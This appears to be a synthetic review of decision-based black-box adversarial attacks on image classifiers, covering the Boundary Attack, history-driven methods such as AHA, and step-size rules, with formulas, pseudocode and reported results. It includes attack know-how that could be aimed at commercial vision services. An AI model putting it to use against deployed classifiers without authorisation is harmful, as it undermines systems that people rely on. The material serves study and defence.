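# Decision-based black-box attacks on image classifiers: history-driven search, projection methods and query budgets

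## The label-only setting and the Boundary Attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies a photograph as a tiger cat, but classifies it as a bus after a small, specific change to the pixels. Such inputs are a security concern wherever people rely on a classifier, and they also show a difference between how people and networks process images.

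A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, searches for adversarial examples using only the label the classifier returns for each image. The attacker submits an image, reads the label, changes the image and submits it again. Outsiders attacking a commercial service usually have only this level of access, and the difficulty is the number of submissions, or queries, they need. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, was by their account the first attack of this kind to work on deep networks and on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A full run could take more than a million queries for a single image.

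Most later work tries to reduce the number of queries, and two ideas recur. One is to learn from earlier answers. *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, AHA, that uses the outcomes of previous attempts to guide each new one. The other is to search in a smaller space, as the same lead authors had done a year earlier in the Projection and Probability-driven Black-box Attack (PPBA). PPBA as published reads the classifier's confidence scores, so it is not a decision-based attack, but its way of shrinking the search can also be used in the label-only setting.

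### Terms

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes d 150,528. A classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed set, typically by computing a score for every label and returning the label with the highest score. The classifier under attack is the victim model, and the clean image the attacker wants to stay close to is the source image. In each query, the attacker submits one image and reads one answer. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one source image.

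An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular label that the attacker chose beforehand. Either goal splits the space of images into an adversarial region, where the model returns a label the attacker wants, and the rest. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, reserve the term "adversarial example" for an image that lies in the adversarial region and within a set distance of the source. They call any image in the region that is too far from the source an adversarial point, and it may look nothing like the source. Adversarial points are often easy to find, but it is harder to find one close enough to the source to be an adversarial example.

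The decision boundary is the surface where the returned label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines it through a function S. For a targeted attack, S(x) is the score of the chosen label minus the highest score among the others. For an untargeted attack, it is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original one. The image x is adversarial when S(x) is positive, and the boundary is the set of images for which S(x) = 0. A label-only attacker learns only whether S(x) is positive.

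Two norms are used to measure how far an altered image lies from its source. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all d pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If an attacker shifts every value of a 224 by 224 RGB image by 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. A bound on one norm therefore constrains the other only loosely, and attacks built for one often do poorly on the other.

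Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues found that, on datasets with many classes, the median distance was about an order of magnitude larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted attacks with the same number of queries. One reason is that the target class is hard to find. Yuan and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet images, picked a random target class for each, and moved away from the image in a direction derived from a picture outside that class. Only 0.5% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 10.1% of directions derived from a picture of the target class.

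### What one query reveals

An attacker with full access to a network (the white-box setting) can compute the gradient in one backward pass. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each of the 150,528 pixel values, so the attacker knows how to change the image.

A score-based attacker sees the confidence scores but not the network's internals. Because the scores respond to small changes in the image, the attacker can estimate the slope by making a change and measuring the difference in the scores. Doing this for every pixel value takes 2d queries per gradient estimate, according to Li and colleagues, or about 300,000 here. Other methods need fewer queries, because the attacker can learn from even a single query whether a small change helped, and by how much.

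Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) show in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that replacing scores with labels turns the smooth objective a white-box attacker would minimise into a step function, flat nearly everywhere with sudden jumps. A small change to the image almost always leaves the label the same, so the measured difference is zero and doesn't indicate which direction to search. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Policy-Driven Attack* that the search has to stay near the decision boundary, because only there can a small change flip the label. Even there, the attacker learns from each query only whether the submitted point is adversarial.

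An attacker can avoid querying the victim model by using a transfer attack, which means training or borrowing a surrogate model, attacking it with full access, and hoping that the result also fools the victim. Brendel and colleagues object that this needs a good surrogate, often trained on similar data, and that models hardened against transferred examples resist it well. They argue for label-only attacks partly for these reasons and partly because they are more realistic, since deployed systems rarely give out scores.

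### How researchers measure success

Li and colleagues report three measures, which between them cover most of what the field uses.

The simplest measure for comparing attacks is the mean L2 norm of the perturbation at a fixed query budget. Every run stops after the same number of queries, say 20,000, and the remaining distances to the source images are averaged. The comparison uses distance because a method that keeps only adversarial points always ends with a misclassified image.

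The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack reduces the perturbation below a set norm within the query budget. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues set the threshold at √(0.001 × d). At d = 150,528, this gives an L2 norm of about 12.3, or a typical change of 0.03 per pixel value, which is about 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The success rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

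The norm-query curve plots the mean norm against the number of queries. The area under it is lower, and therefore better, when an attack reduces the norm early. Dividing the area by the query budget gives the average norm over the whole run.

These measures can rank attacks differently. In Li and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-50 image classifier, HopSkipJumpAttack and its subspace-searching variant QEBA ended at almost the same mean norm (12.0 and 12.1). QEBA had a 28% smaller area, so it reduced the norm sooner, but HopSkipJumpAttack had a higher success rate (65% against 57%). Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker has 2,000 queries or 20,000. Comparisons across papers also need care because Chen and colleagues report medians, Li and colleagues report means, and Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values.

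### The Boundary Attack, step by step

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts at an adversarial point far from the source image and moves towards the source, accepting only points that are still adversarial. Most earlier attacks started at the source and moved outwards until the label changed.

To start an untargeted attack, the attacker draws every pixel value at random and repeats this until the victim model returns something other than the original label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the victim model already places in the target class, such as a photograph of a dalmatian when the aim is to have a tiger cat labelled "dalmatian".

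Each move then has two parts. Write x for the current point, x_s for the source image and D for the L2 distance between them. The source step goes straight towards the source and covers a fraction a of the distance. The random step goes in a sampled direction and has length b times D. To get that direction the attacker draws a list η of d independent values from a normal distribution and scales it to the right length. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with a and b in place of their Greek letters, the proposed point is

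x_new = x + a · (x_s − x) + b · D · η/‖η‖

where ‖η‖ is the L2 norm of η. The original attack adds one refinement: after the random step it pulls the point back onto the sphere of radius D around the source, so that the random step alone does not change the distance. It also keeps all pixel values within the permitted range.

The attacker submits x_new. If the victim model still returns a wanted label, x_new becomes the current point. If not, the attacker stays at x and draws a new random direction. The attack repeats this loop and uses some extra queries to adjust a and b as the walk proceeds. It has converged when a has shrunk to nearly zero.

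Once the current point is on the boundary, a step straight towards the source would usually cross it, and the image would no longer be misclassified. Besides exploring, the random sideways step can by chance move the point deeper into the adversarial region, which leaves room for a short step towards the source.

### Three meanings of "projection"

Brendel and colleagues call the return to the sphere "projecting", a word that researchers in this field widely use for operations with little in common.

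"Projection" in the name PPBA means mapping into a subspace. The attacker only proposes changes that lie in a lower-dimensional set of directions, such as smooth patterns. This restriction uses no queries, but it affects which changes the attack can find.

Yan and colleagues use the same word for returning a point to the decision boundary by binary search. The attacker starts with an adversarial image and a non-adversarial one, usually the source, and queries the point halfway between them. The returned label shows which half contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the step on that half. For the L2 norm, Chen and colleagues prescribe a precision of d to the power −3/2 times the segment's length. At that precision, a 224 by 224 image needs about 26 queries for each return to the boundary.

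The remaining sense of projection is clipping to an allowed norm. If no pixel value may differ from the source by more than 0.03, the attacker cuts every larger difference back to 0.03. This is arithmetic and needs no queries. In the L-infinity version of their attack, Chen and colleagues clip each pixel value to within some radius of the source and use binary search, which does need queries, to find the radius at which the clipped image reaches the boundary.

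### Why the walk takes so many queries

Brendel and colleagues counted how many times each of several attacks ran ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward passes (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients). The Carlini and Wagner attack, also white-box and more thorough, needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used 1,200,000 forward passes and no backward passes. Its perturbations were about as small as those from the white-box attacks, so labels carry enough information to find small perturbations, but extracting it takes far more forward passes.

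Most attackers do not need the attack to converge. In the tiger cat example, after about 10,000 queries people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dalmatian. Cheng and colleagues later ran the untargeted attack on ResNet-50 and recorded a mean L2 norm of 5.98 after 123,407 queries and 3.77 after 260,797. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's cloud vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. The attacker also pays for every call and sends a conspicuous stream of near-identical images.

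Chen and colleagues also measured the attack at smaller budgets. Their median L2 norms for the Boundary Attack on two ResNet models were:

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072), untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet (d = 150,528), untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

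In the targeted attack on ImageNet, the distance only halved between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, while on the small images of CIFAR-10 it fell by more than 90%.

A short calculation shows how the number of pixel values affects the attack. Suppose that the current point lies on the decision boundary and that the boundary is flat nearby. Let θ be the angle between the boundary normal (the perpendicular pointing into the adversarial region) and the line from the source image to the current point. The source step, of length aD, moves the point out of the adversarial region to a distance aD cos θ from the boundary.

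The random step has to make up for that, and only its component along the boundary normal helps. Here high dimension hurts. A random direction among d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, and its component along the normal behaves like z/√d, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The random step thus gains bDz/√d. The move succeeds when the gain exceeds the loss, and D cancels:

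z > (a/b) · √d · cos θ

When a is zero, the step is purely sideways and should succeed if z is above zero, which is half the time. Brendel and colleagues use this to tune b. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps stay adversarial, the step is too long to treat the boundary as flat.

Now put in numbers. This is an illustrative calculation, with θ held fixed. Let d be 150,528, so that √d is about 388, let cos θ be 0.1, and let b be 0.01. Equal steps are hopeless: with a = b, z would have to exceed 38.8, and a normal draw practically never exceeds 5. For one move in five to succeed the threshold must be 0.84, and that forces a down to about 0.0002. Each success then takes 0.02% off the distance, and the random step gives a little back, because a sideways step of relative length b lengthens the line to the source by a fraction b²/2, here 0.005%. (The original attack's return to the sphere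 removes this lengthening but uses up an equal part of the inward push.)

| Relative source step a | z must exceed | Moves that succeed | Successes in 20,000 queries | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.39 | 35% | about 7,000 | 71% |
| 0.0002 | 0.84 | 20% | 4,000 | 51% |
| 0.0005 | 1.94 | 2.6% | about 500 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 3.88 | 0.005% | 1 | nearly 100% |

(The second row uses the unrounded value, 0.000217.) So 20,000 queries about halve the distance, and changing a in either direction gives a worse result. Longer random steps help only up to a point, since the loss grows with the square of b. The real pace would be better, though of the same order, because the calculation starts every move exactly on the boundary, whereas a successful move ends a little inside the adversarial region and leaves some slack for the next.

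The result resembles the last row of Chen and colleagues' measurements partly by luck. In the untargeted row for the same network, the norm fell by a factor of almost 14, which a fixed angle cannot explain. The angle changes during a walk. If the boundary were flat all the way, cos θ would equal the distance from the source to the nearest point of the boundary divided by D, so at cos θ = 0.1 the current point would be ten times further from the source than necessary. A start in random noise can have a much smaller cos θ, which permits longer source steps. As the walk gets closer to the source, cos θ rises towards 1 and the permitted step shrinks. This still does not explain why the untargeted runs gained so little before 5,000 queries and so much after. The attack's adjustment of its own step sizes presumably contributes.

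Li and colleagues cite *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) as evidence for the assumption of flatness. In it, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that if the boundary curves little enough, an image must move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the best direction before its label changes. The condition is strict, because for a random direction the curvature times the distance to the nearest boundary point must not exceed a small constant divided by d. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. But the √d relation held closely for the deep networks they tested, which would be odd if boundaries near natural images were strongly curved in most directions.

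A decision boundary that is flat in most directions can still curve in others. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) includes cross-sections of one network's boundary near a single image, some nearly straight and others sharply curved, depending on the plane of the cut. The Boundary Attack can tolerate this because a short random step spreads over all directions and has only a small component along any curved one. An attack that concentrates its steps on a few chosen directions is more vulnerable to curvature, which is a reason to re-estimate the boundary's shape as the current point moves.

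The success-chance formula also shows how the attack could be improved. The factor √d appears because the random directions are chosen without any information about the boundary normal; a direction that leaned even modestly towards the normal would do better than thousands of random draws. Earlier query results contain hints about where the normal lies, but the Boundary Attack uses them only to tune its step sizes. At a 20% success rate, four of every five queries produce no movement, and Chen and colleagues single out these discarded moves as a source of the attack's inefficiency. Brendel and colleagues had themselves suggested, at the end of their paper, that the choice of direction might depend on the recent history of successes and failures.

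## Using past answers to choose the next direction

The Boundary Attack draws every random step from a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance for every pixel value, regardless of earlier answers. An attacker can use those answers to adjust the mean or the variance. A larger variance for some pixel values makes the steps change those values more, while a nonzero mean biases the steps toward one direction. Three successors of the Boundary Attack differ mainly in which parameter they adjust and in whether they learn from successes, failures or both.

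### A variance learned from successes

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Evolutionary Attack, which adjusts the variance of the distribution it samples candidates from. It builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an optimisation method for functions without usable gradients. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, keeps the better ones and reshapes the distribution to fit them. The Evolutionary Attack uses the smallest version of CMA-ES, which keeps one current point and tries one new candidate at a time. A candidate succeeds only if it is adversarial and closer to the source image than the current point.

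After each success the attacker updates a list p, called the evolution path, which is a fading sum of successful steps:

p ← (1 − c₁) · p + √(c₁(2 − c₁)) · z/σ

Here z is the step that just succeeded, σ is the overall step scale and c₁ is a forgetting rate. The attacker then updates the variance v of each coordinate i, with a second forgetting rate c₂:

v_i ← (1 − c₂) · v_i + c₂ · p_i²

Coordinates that keep moving in the same direction in successful steps get a large variance, so later steps change them more. Each step alters only some coordinates, chosen with probability proportional to these variances.

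Squaring the entries of the evolution path to update the variances discards their signs. For example, if the walk has succeeded several times by brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbour, the path has one positive and one negative entry, but both variances are large. The next step is then equally likely to repeat the pattern, reverse it, brighten both pixels or darken both. Li and colleagues call the variance "sign-independent" for this reason and blame it for unstable sampling.

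A full covariance matrix would also record which pixel values should move together. Dong and colleagues search 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 coordinates, for which the matrix would have about 37 million entries. They consider this too many and keep only the 6,075 on the diagonal. Even the full matrix would not restore the sign, because a normal distribution with mean zero always gives a step and its opposite the same probability. When the source step has carried the point out of the adversarial region, a zero-mean random step can therefore bring it back at most half the time. Good variances only raise the chance towards that limit, by concentrating the step on the pixels that matter to the boundary.

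Dong and colleagues keep the source step and justify it with a theorem. If the random step has n coordinates, each with variance σ², the chance that it shortens the distance D to the source is at most 4D²/(σ²n²). They conclude that one success would take on the order of n² samples. That holds for a fixed σ, but an attacker can shrink the steps as n grows. For a step of 1% of the distance on a 224 by 224 image, the bound is 27%, and a direct calculation gives about 2.6%. The source step therefore saves many queries, but a walk without it could still make progress.

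In the paper's supplementary material, Dong and colleagues test the attack on 100 ImageNet images. After 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, the mean squared error of the untargeted perturbations was 0.00018, compared with 0.0046 for the Boundary Attack. Because mean squared error grows with the square of a perturbation's length, the perturbations were about a fifth as long as the Boundary Attack's. In the targeted attack, they were a little under a third as long. These figures measure the whole method, which also searches a smaller space than the Boundary Attack, so they do not isolate the variance's contribution.

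### A mean learned from failures

A failed query is also informative because the step crossed the boundary, so the opposite step probably leads away from it. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, built their Customized Adversarial Boundary attack (CAB) on this observation. The attacker stores the random directions of all failed steps since the last success, averages them, and uses the negative of that average as the mean of the next random draw. After a success, the attacker deletes the stored directions because the current point has moved.

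CAB also changes the variance, but it doesn't use past answers to do so. It makes the standard deviation for each pixel value proportional to the remaining difference from the source image, and it alters only the 20% of pixel values where that difference is largest. Shi and colleagues argue that this choice maximises the expected reduction in distance. Their argument ignores whether the new point is still adversarial, and the source step already reduces the distance directly. A simpler reason for the choice is that changing pixel values already close to the source can reduce the distance only slightly.

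Remembering failures reduced the median L2 norm by only 3% to 8%. Shi and colleagues tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs, starting from images made with a transfer attack and allowing 300 queries for each. The customised variance alone reduced the norm from 0.496 to 0.314, and adding the memory of failures reduced it to 0.304. When the attack also shortened its steps after every success, the memory reduced the norm from 0.293 to 0.269.

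This is probably partly because the memory keeps failures only briefly. If 30% of queries succeed, there are on average only 2.3 failures between successes, and the average of two or three random directions in thousands of dimensions is mostly noise. Shi and colleagues expect the stored failures to matter more late in an attack, when successes are rarer, but a run of 300 queries may end before then. CAB as a whole still did better than its rivals at that budget. From random starting points on CIFAR-10, it reduced the median norm from 8.43 to 5.41, while the Evolutionary Attack reached 5.81 and the Boundary Attack 6.69.

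### AHA: a mean learned from both

AHA, by Li and colleagues, leaves the variance at 1 for every coordinate and learns only a mean, which it updates after every query. The reasoning rests on the flatness of the boundary near the current point. If a direction has just kept the point adversarial, a similar direction should do so again, and if it has just failed, its opposite is the better guess. With μ for the mean, η for the sampled direction and g for the forgetting rate, the update is:

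after a success: μ ← (1 − g) · μ + g · η

after a failure: μ ← (1 − g) · μ − g · η

Li and colleagues set g to 0.01. In pseudocode, with x, x_s, a and b as in the Boundary Attack, the attack runs as follows:

```
x = an image of the target class
μ = 0
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    D     = L2 distance from x to x_s
    η     = μ + fresh standard normal noise
    η'    = η enlarged to the size of the image
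    x_new = x + a·(x_s − x) + b·D·η'/‖η'‖
    submit x_new to the victim model
    if the model returns the target label:
        x = x_new
        μ = (1 − g)·μ + g·η
    otherwise:
        μ = (1 − g)·μ − g·η
    every 30 queries: adjust a
```

AHA computes x_new with the Boundary Attack's formula and changes only the source of η. The enlargement is needed because AHA samples on a grid with a quarter of the image's height and width. Unlike the Evolutionary Attack, AHA accepts every adversarial point, even one slightly further from the source. Li and colleagues chose this rule to keep the walk from getting stuck in a local optimum. AHA adjusts a according to how much recent moves reduced the distance to the source. The memory requires no queries and takes up no more storage than a single sample.

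### What the update does on a flat boundary

The two update rules look symmetrical, but they are not, because the sample η already contains the mean. Write η = μ + ε, where ε is the fresh noise, and substitute:

after a success: μ ← μ + g · ε

after a failure: μ ← (1 − 2g) · μ − g · ε

After a success, the attack adds 1% of the fresh noise to the mean. After a failure, it shrinks the mean by 2% and subtracts 1% of the fresh noise. Old information therefore fades only after failures, which makes sense because a run of successes suggests that the mean still points the right way.

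Suppose, for illustration, that the boundary is flat and the attacker keeps adjusting the step sizes so that 30% of queries succeed. Li and colleagues observed a rate somewhat below that. Let u be the component of μ along the boundary normal, and let z be the same component of the fresh noise, which follows a standard normal distribution. In the Boundary Attack, a step succeeds when z exceeds a threshold t that depends on the step sizes. When μ is added to the noise, a step succeeds when u + z exceeds t.

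For 30% of steps to succeed, t − u must be 0.524. The standard normal density at that value is 0.348, which is also what the successes contribute to the average of z over all queries. Because z averages zero overall, the failures contribute −0.348, and the update rule flips their sign. The expected change in u per query is then

g · 0.348 + g · 0.348 − 2g · 0.7 · u

The first term comes from successes, the second from failures, and the third from the shrinking that happens in 70% of queries. The change is zero when u = 0.348/0.7, or about 0.50, so the mean settles half a standard deviation along the normal, on the adversarial side. The threshold t is then 0.524 + 0.497 = 1.02. A draw without memory exceeds 1.02 only about 15% of the time, so the memory doubles the success rate to 30%. Equivalently, at a 30% success rate, the memory lets the attacker make the source step almost twice as long.

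The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate with memory | Mean along the normal (standard deviations) | Success rate of the same steps without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 21% |

The benefit shrinks as successes become rarer. Failures then make up most of the queries, and each one provides little information about the normal but removes 2% of the mean.

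The forgetting rate g affects how fast the mean settles and how much noise it picks up on the way, but not where it settles. At a 30% success rate, the mean loses 1.4% of its length per query, so its memory spans about 1/0.014, or roughly 70, queries. In every direction other than the normal, the mean fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. AHA samples 9,408 coordinates for a 224 by 224 image, and across them these fluctuations add up to a length of about 5.8, compared with 0.5 along the normal. The mean is therefore a poor estimate of the normal, at an angle of about 85 degrees to it. But the fresh noise has a length of about 97, so the unwanted part of the mean barely alters the step, while a shift of half a standard deviation along the normal makes a large difference.

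All this depends on the boundary keeping its orientation while the memory lasts. In 70 queries, about 21 moves succeed. With random steps of 1% of the distance to the source, these moves carry the point sideways by about 5% of that distance. If the boundary bends sharply over that stretch, the mean is shifted along an old normal. The memory is useless once the normal has turned by a right angle. Beyond that it does harm, because it biases steps towards the wrong side until enough failures have erased it. The figure of 70 assumes that the attacker keeps resizing the steps to hold the success rate steady. With fixed step sizes, recovery takes about twice as long.

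### Successes, failures or both

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three versions of AHA to test which past answers are useful. The mean L2 norm was 7.465 when AHA learned only from successful queries, 6.950 when it learned only from failed ones, and 6.203 when it learned from both. They attribute this order to the larger number of failures to learn from, since fewer than 30% of queries succeed.

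The flat-boundary calculation points to a different explanation. Successes are rarer than failures, but each one is more informative. At a 30% success rate, z averages 1.16 among successes and −0.50 among failures, so the two groups move the mean towards the normal by the same amount in total. However, only failure updates shrink the existing mean. An attack that learns from failures alone therefore settles at a mean of 0.25, half the usual level, while one that learns from successes alone gives full weight to steps that worked thousands of queries ago, even after the boundary's direction has changed. This would produce the order that Li and colleagues found, provided that their restricted versions skipped the update for the other kind of query.

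The ablation supports learning from both kinds of answer over learning from only one. However, it includes no run with the memory switched off, so it does not measure how much AHA's memory helps compared with having none.

### Remembering every query

A mean or a variance reduces the whole query history to one number per coordinate. PPBA's per-coordinate record and the momentum used in some ray searches are similarly compact. BayesAttack, from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021), instead keeps every query. It also has a different goal, which is to find any misclassified image within a preset norm limit, and it stops at the first success.

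The method is Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique for problems that allow only a few trials. The attacker fits a Gaussian process to the past queries, which gives an expected outcome and a measure of uncertainty for every untried perturbation. The attacker then submits the perturbation with the largest expected improvement over the best outcome so far, adds the answer to the record and refits the model. Because Bayesian optimisation works badly in high dimensions, Shukla and colleagues search fewer than a thousand coordinates, which represent low-frequency waves for the L2 norm and coarse blocks of pixels for the L-infinity norm.

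When the classifier returns only labels, Shukla and colleagues score a failure as −1 and a success as 0. The attack ends at the first success, however, so every stored outcome is −1. A model fitted to these outcomes can show which regions the attacker has already visited, but not which are more promising. As Shukla and colleagues acknowledge, the useful part is the model's uncertainty, which steers new queries away from old ones.

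BayesAttack still performed well at small budgets. Within 1,000 queries and an L2 norm of 20, it fooled ResNet-50 on 66.7% of images, compared with 28.4% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 27.0% for the Boundary Attack. At a norm of 5, it succeeded on 20.1%, compared with 7.0% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 8.5% for the Boundary Attack. Much of this advantage seems to come from searching a low-frequency space. BayesAttack's success rate at a norm of 20 fell to 33.3% when it used random vectors instead of low-frequency waves. Shukla and colleagues also applied the low-frequency space to Sign-OPT, a ray-search attack that keeps no such record, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 56.0%.

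BayesAttack's successful attacks took 55 queries on average, so at most 11% of them can have needed 500 or more. Most therefore succeeded while the record of past answers was still short. A comparison with plain random sampling in the same low-frequency space would test what that record adds, but Shukla and colleagues do not report one.

### Remembering across images

All of these attacks start each new image with no information from earlier ones. The Policy-Driven Attack of Yan and colleagues retains information from earlier images in the weights of a neural network. This policy network takes the current point, the original label and the target label, and outputs the mean of a normal distribution over search directions.

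In each round, the attacker measures how much the network's suggested direction shortens the distance to the source, then draws 25 directions around that suggestion. A direction receives a reward of 1 if it leads to an adversarial point no further from the source than the current one, and 2 if it shortens the distance by at least a quarter as much as the suggested direction did. Checking this takes at most two queries per direction. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning rule, then adjusts the network so that directions with higher rewards become more probable.

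The network contains an image classifier. To produce its output, the network subtracts this classifier's score for the original label from its score for the wanted label, takes the gradient of the difference, and adds a learned vector that is the same for every input. If the internal classifier comes to agree with the victim model near the boundary, this gradient points along the boundary normal. The attacker is in effect training a surrogate model on the victim's labels.

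Yan and colleagues pre-train the network on earlier attacks against the same victim model. Their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how much depends on this step. The figures are mean L2 norms for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 25,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.27 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| Learned vector only, no network | 7.31 | 2.98 | 1.65 |
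| Network without pre-training | 9.05 | 4.99 | 1.67 |
| Network pre-trained on 50 images | 3.03 | 2.32 | 1.63 |
| Network pre-trained on 5,000 images | 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.64 |

The version with only the learned vector closely resembles AHA, which also learns a single mean during the attack, and it performs about as well as HopSkipJumpAttack. An untrained network does worse than the learned vector alone. The pre-trained network has a large lead at 100 queries, but the lead is gone by 25,000. The pattern is the same on ImageNet against the ResNet-18 classifier. After 100 queries, the pre-trained network reaches a mean norm of 12.0, compared with 36.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack, but after 10,000 the figures are 2.92 and 2.88.

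Yan and colleagues leave the pre-training queries out of these budgets because, they argue, an attacker with many images to alter can spread those queries across them. For ImageNet, they gathered 50,000 images and sampled 500 directions per round for each. Even one round per image and one query per direction would take 25 million queries. Spread over the 1,000 images in their test, that is 25,000 queries per image, which equals their largest budget.

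An attacker can avoid most of this by pre-training against a different model. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the intended victim (a Wide ResNet) reached a mean perturbation norm of 0.70 after 100 queries. Networks trained on two other classifiers reached 2.06 and 2.03, still lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's 3.04. By 25,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had achieved a lower norm than those two networks, so Yan and colleagues suggest using such a network to supply good starting points for other attacks.

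### Adapting a whole population

In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) return to CMA-ES, but use its original form, which samples many candidates at a time. Their attack, DACES, usually draws 23 perturbations per generation. It ranks them by size, with a heavy penalty for any that fails to change the label, and moves the mean of the distribution towards a weighted average of the better half. It also adapts a separate variance for each coordinate. DACES's mean is a complete perturbation of the source image, whereas AHA's is the direction of the next step, but both keep the sign of each coordinate.

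Because the search begins at the source image, the first generation often contains nothing adversarial, and the ranking then contains no information about the label. DACES therefore widens the distribution each generation until one candidate changes the label. Submitting the whole population takes 23 queries per generation, so DACES at first submits only the smallest perturbation and assumes that the others are adversarial too. Once that one fails to fool the model, DACES submits the six or so candidates with the most weight in the update, and it submits the whole population only when most of those six have crossed the boundary. Duwe and colleagues report that this allows 80% more generations for the same query budget.

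DACES was compared with four other attacks at 30,000 queries, using 200 images per network and the area under the norm-query curve, where smaller is better. Averaged over seven ImageNet classifiers, the area was 146,325 for DACES, 186,050 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 255,207 for the Evolutionary Attack. On a vision transformer, however, CGBA, which searches along curved paths, had less than half the area of DACES.

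On CIFAR-100, DACES averaged 40,819 in the paper's own table, behind CGBA at 32,021 and HopSkipJumpAttack at 36,100, although the abstract also claims the best average on that dataset. On the two ResNets in that test, even the Evolutionary Attack did slightly better than DACES. Using a population does clearly save computing time, because a graphics processor can handle many candidates at once. DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet image, while the Evolutionary Attack, which tries one candidate at a time, took 300.

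## Setting the step size, and how the history-driven attack performed

Even with good random directions, an attacker must decide how far to move towards the source image at each step. Long source steps usually fail, and short ones make little progress.

The best step maximises the average gain per query, which is the gain from a success multiplied by the chance of success. In the earlier flat-boundary example of the Boundary Attack, where b was 0.01, the maximum comes at a success rate of about 19%. A success rate of 10% still gives 84% of the best gain per query, and a rate of 30% gives 76%. Lengthening the random step to its optimum in this example, b = 0.03, lowers the best success rate to 12% and raises the gain per query by almost two thirds. On a real boundary, however, longer random steps would run into more curvature.

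### Rules based on the success rate

Most attacks adjust the source step by counting successes. The original Boundary Attack first tests the sideways step alone. If the image stays adversarial, the attack adds a small source step and tests again. It shortens the source step if too few of these second tests succeed and lengthens it if too many do. Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which limit each optimisation step to the area where a simple model of the function is reliable.

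Under the one-fifth rule from evolution strategies, the family of methods that includes CMA-ES, the step size is right when one try in five improves on the current point. According to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), three groups discovered the rule independently, and the figure came from calculations for a strategy that tries one candidate at a time to minimise a sum of squares. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes one fifth as a compromise between the best success rate for that problem and the best success rate for moving along a corridor. A simple version multiplies the step size by a number F after a success and divides it by the fourth root of F after a failure, so one success and four failures cancel out.

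In the Evolutionary Attack, Dong and colleagues apply the rule to the source step:

a ← a · exp(P − 1/5)

Here P is the success rate over several recent tries. If all of them fail, a shrinks by 18%, and if half succeed, it grows by 35%. The random step stays at 1% of the distance to the source. The original calculations concerned the length of a random step, not a deliberate move towards a known point, so they do not justify this use of the rule. The flat-boundary example gives a similar figure, but only for that length of random step.

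A success rate measured over few queries is also unreliable. If the true rate is 20%, the rate observed over 30 queries has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) introduced the Biased Boundary Attack (BBA) in *Guessing Smart*. The attack draws its random steps from distributions chosen to suit images. They found that in runs of fewer than 15,000 queries, the success statistics were so noisy that the original step-size adjustment did more harm than good.

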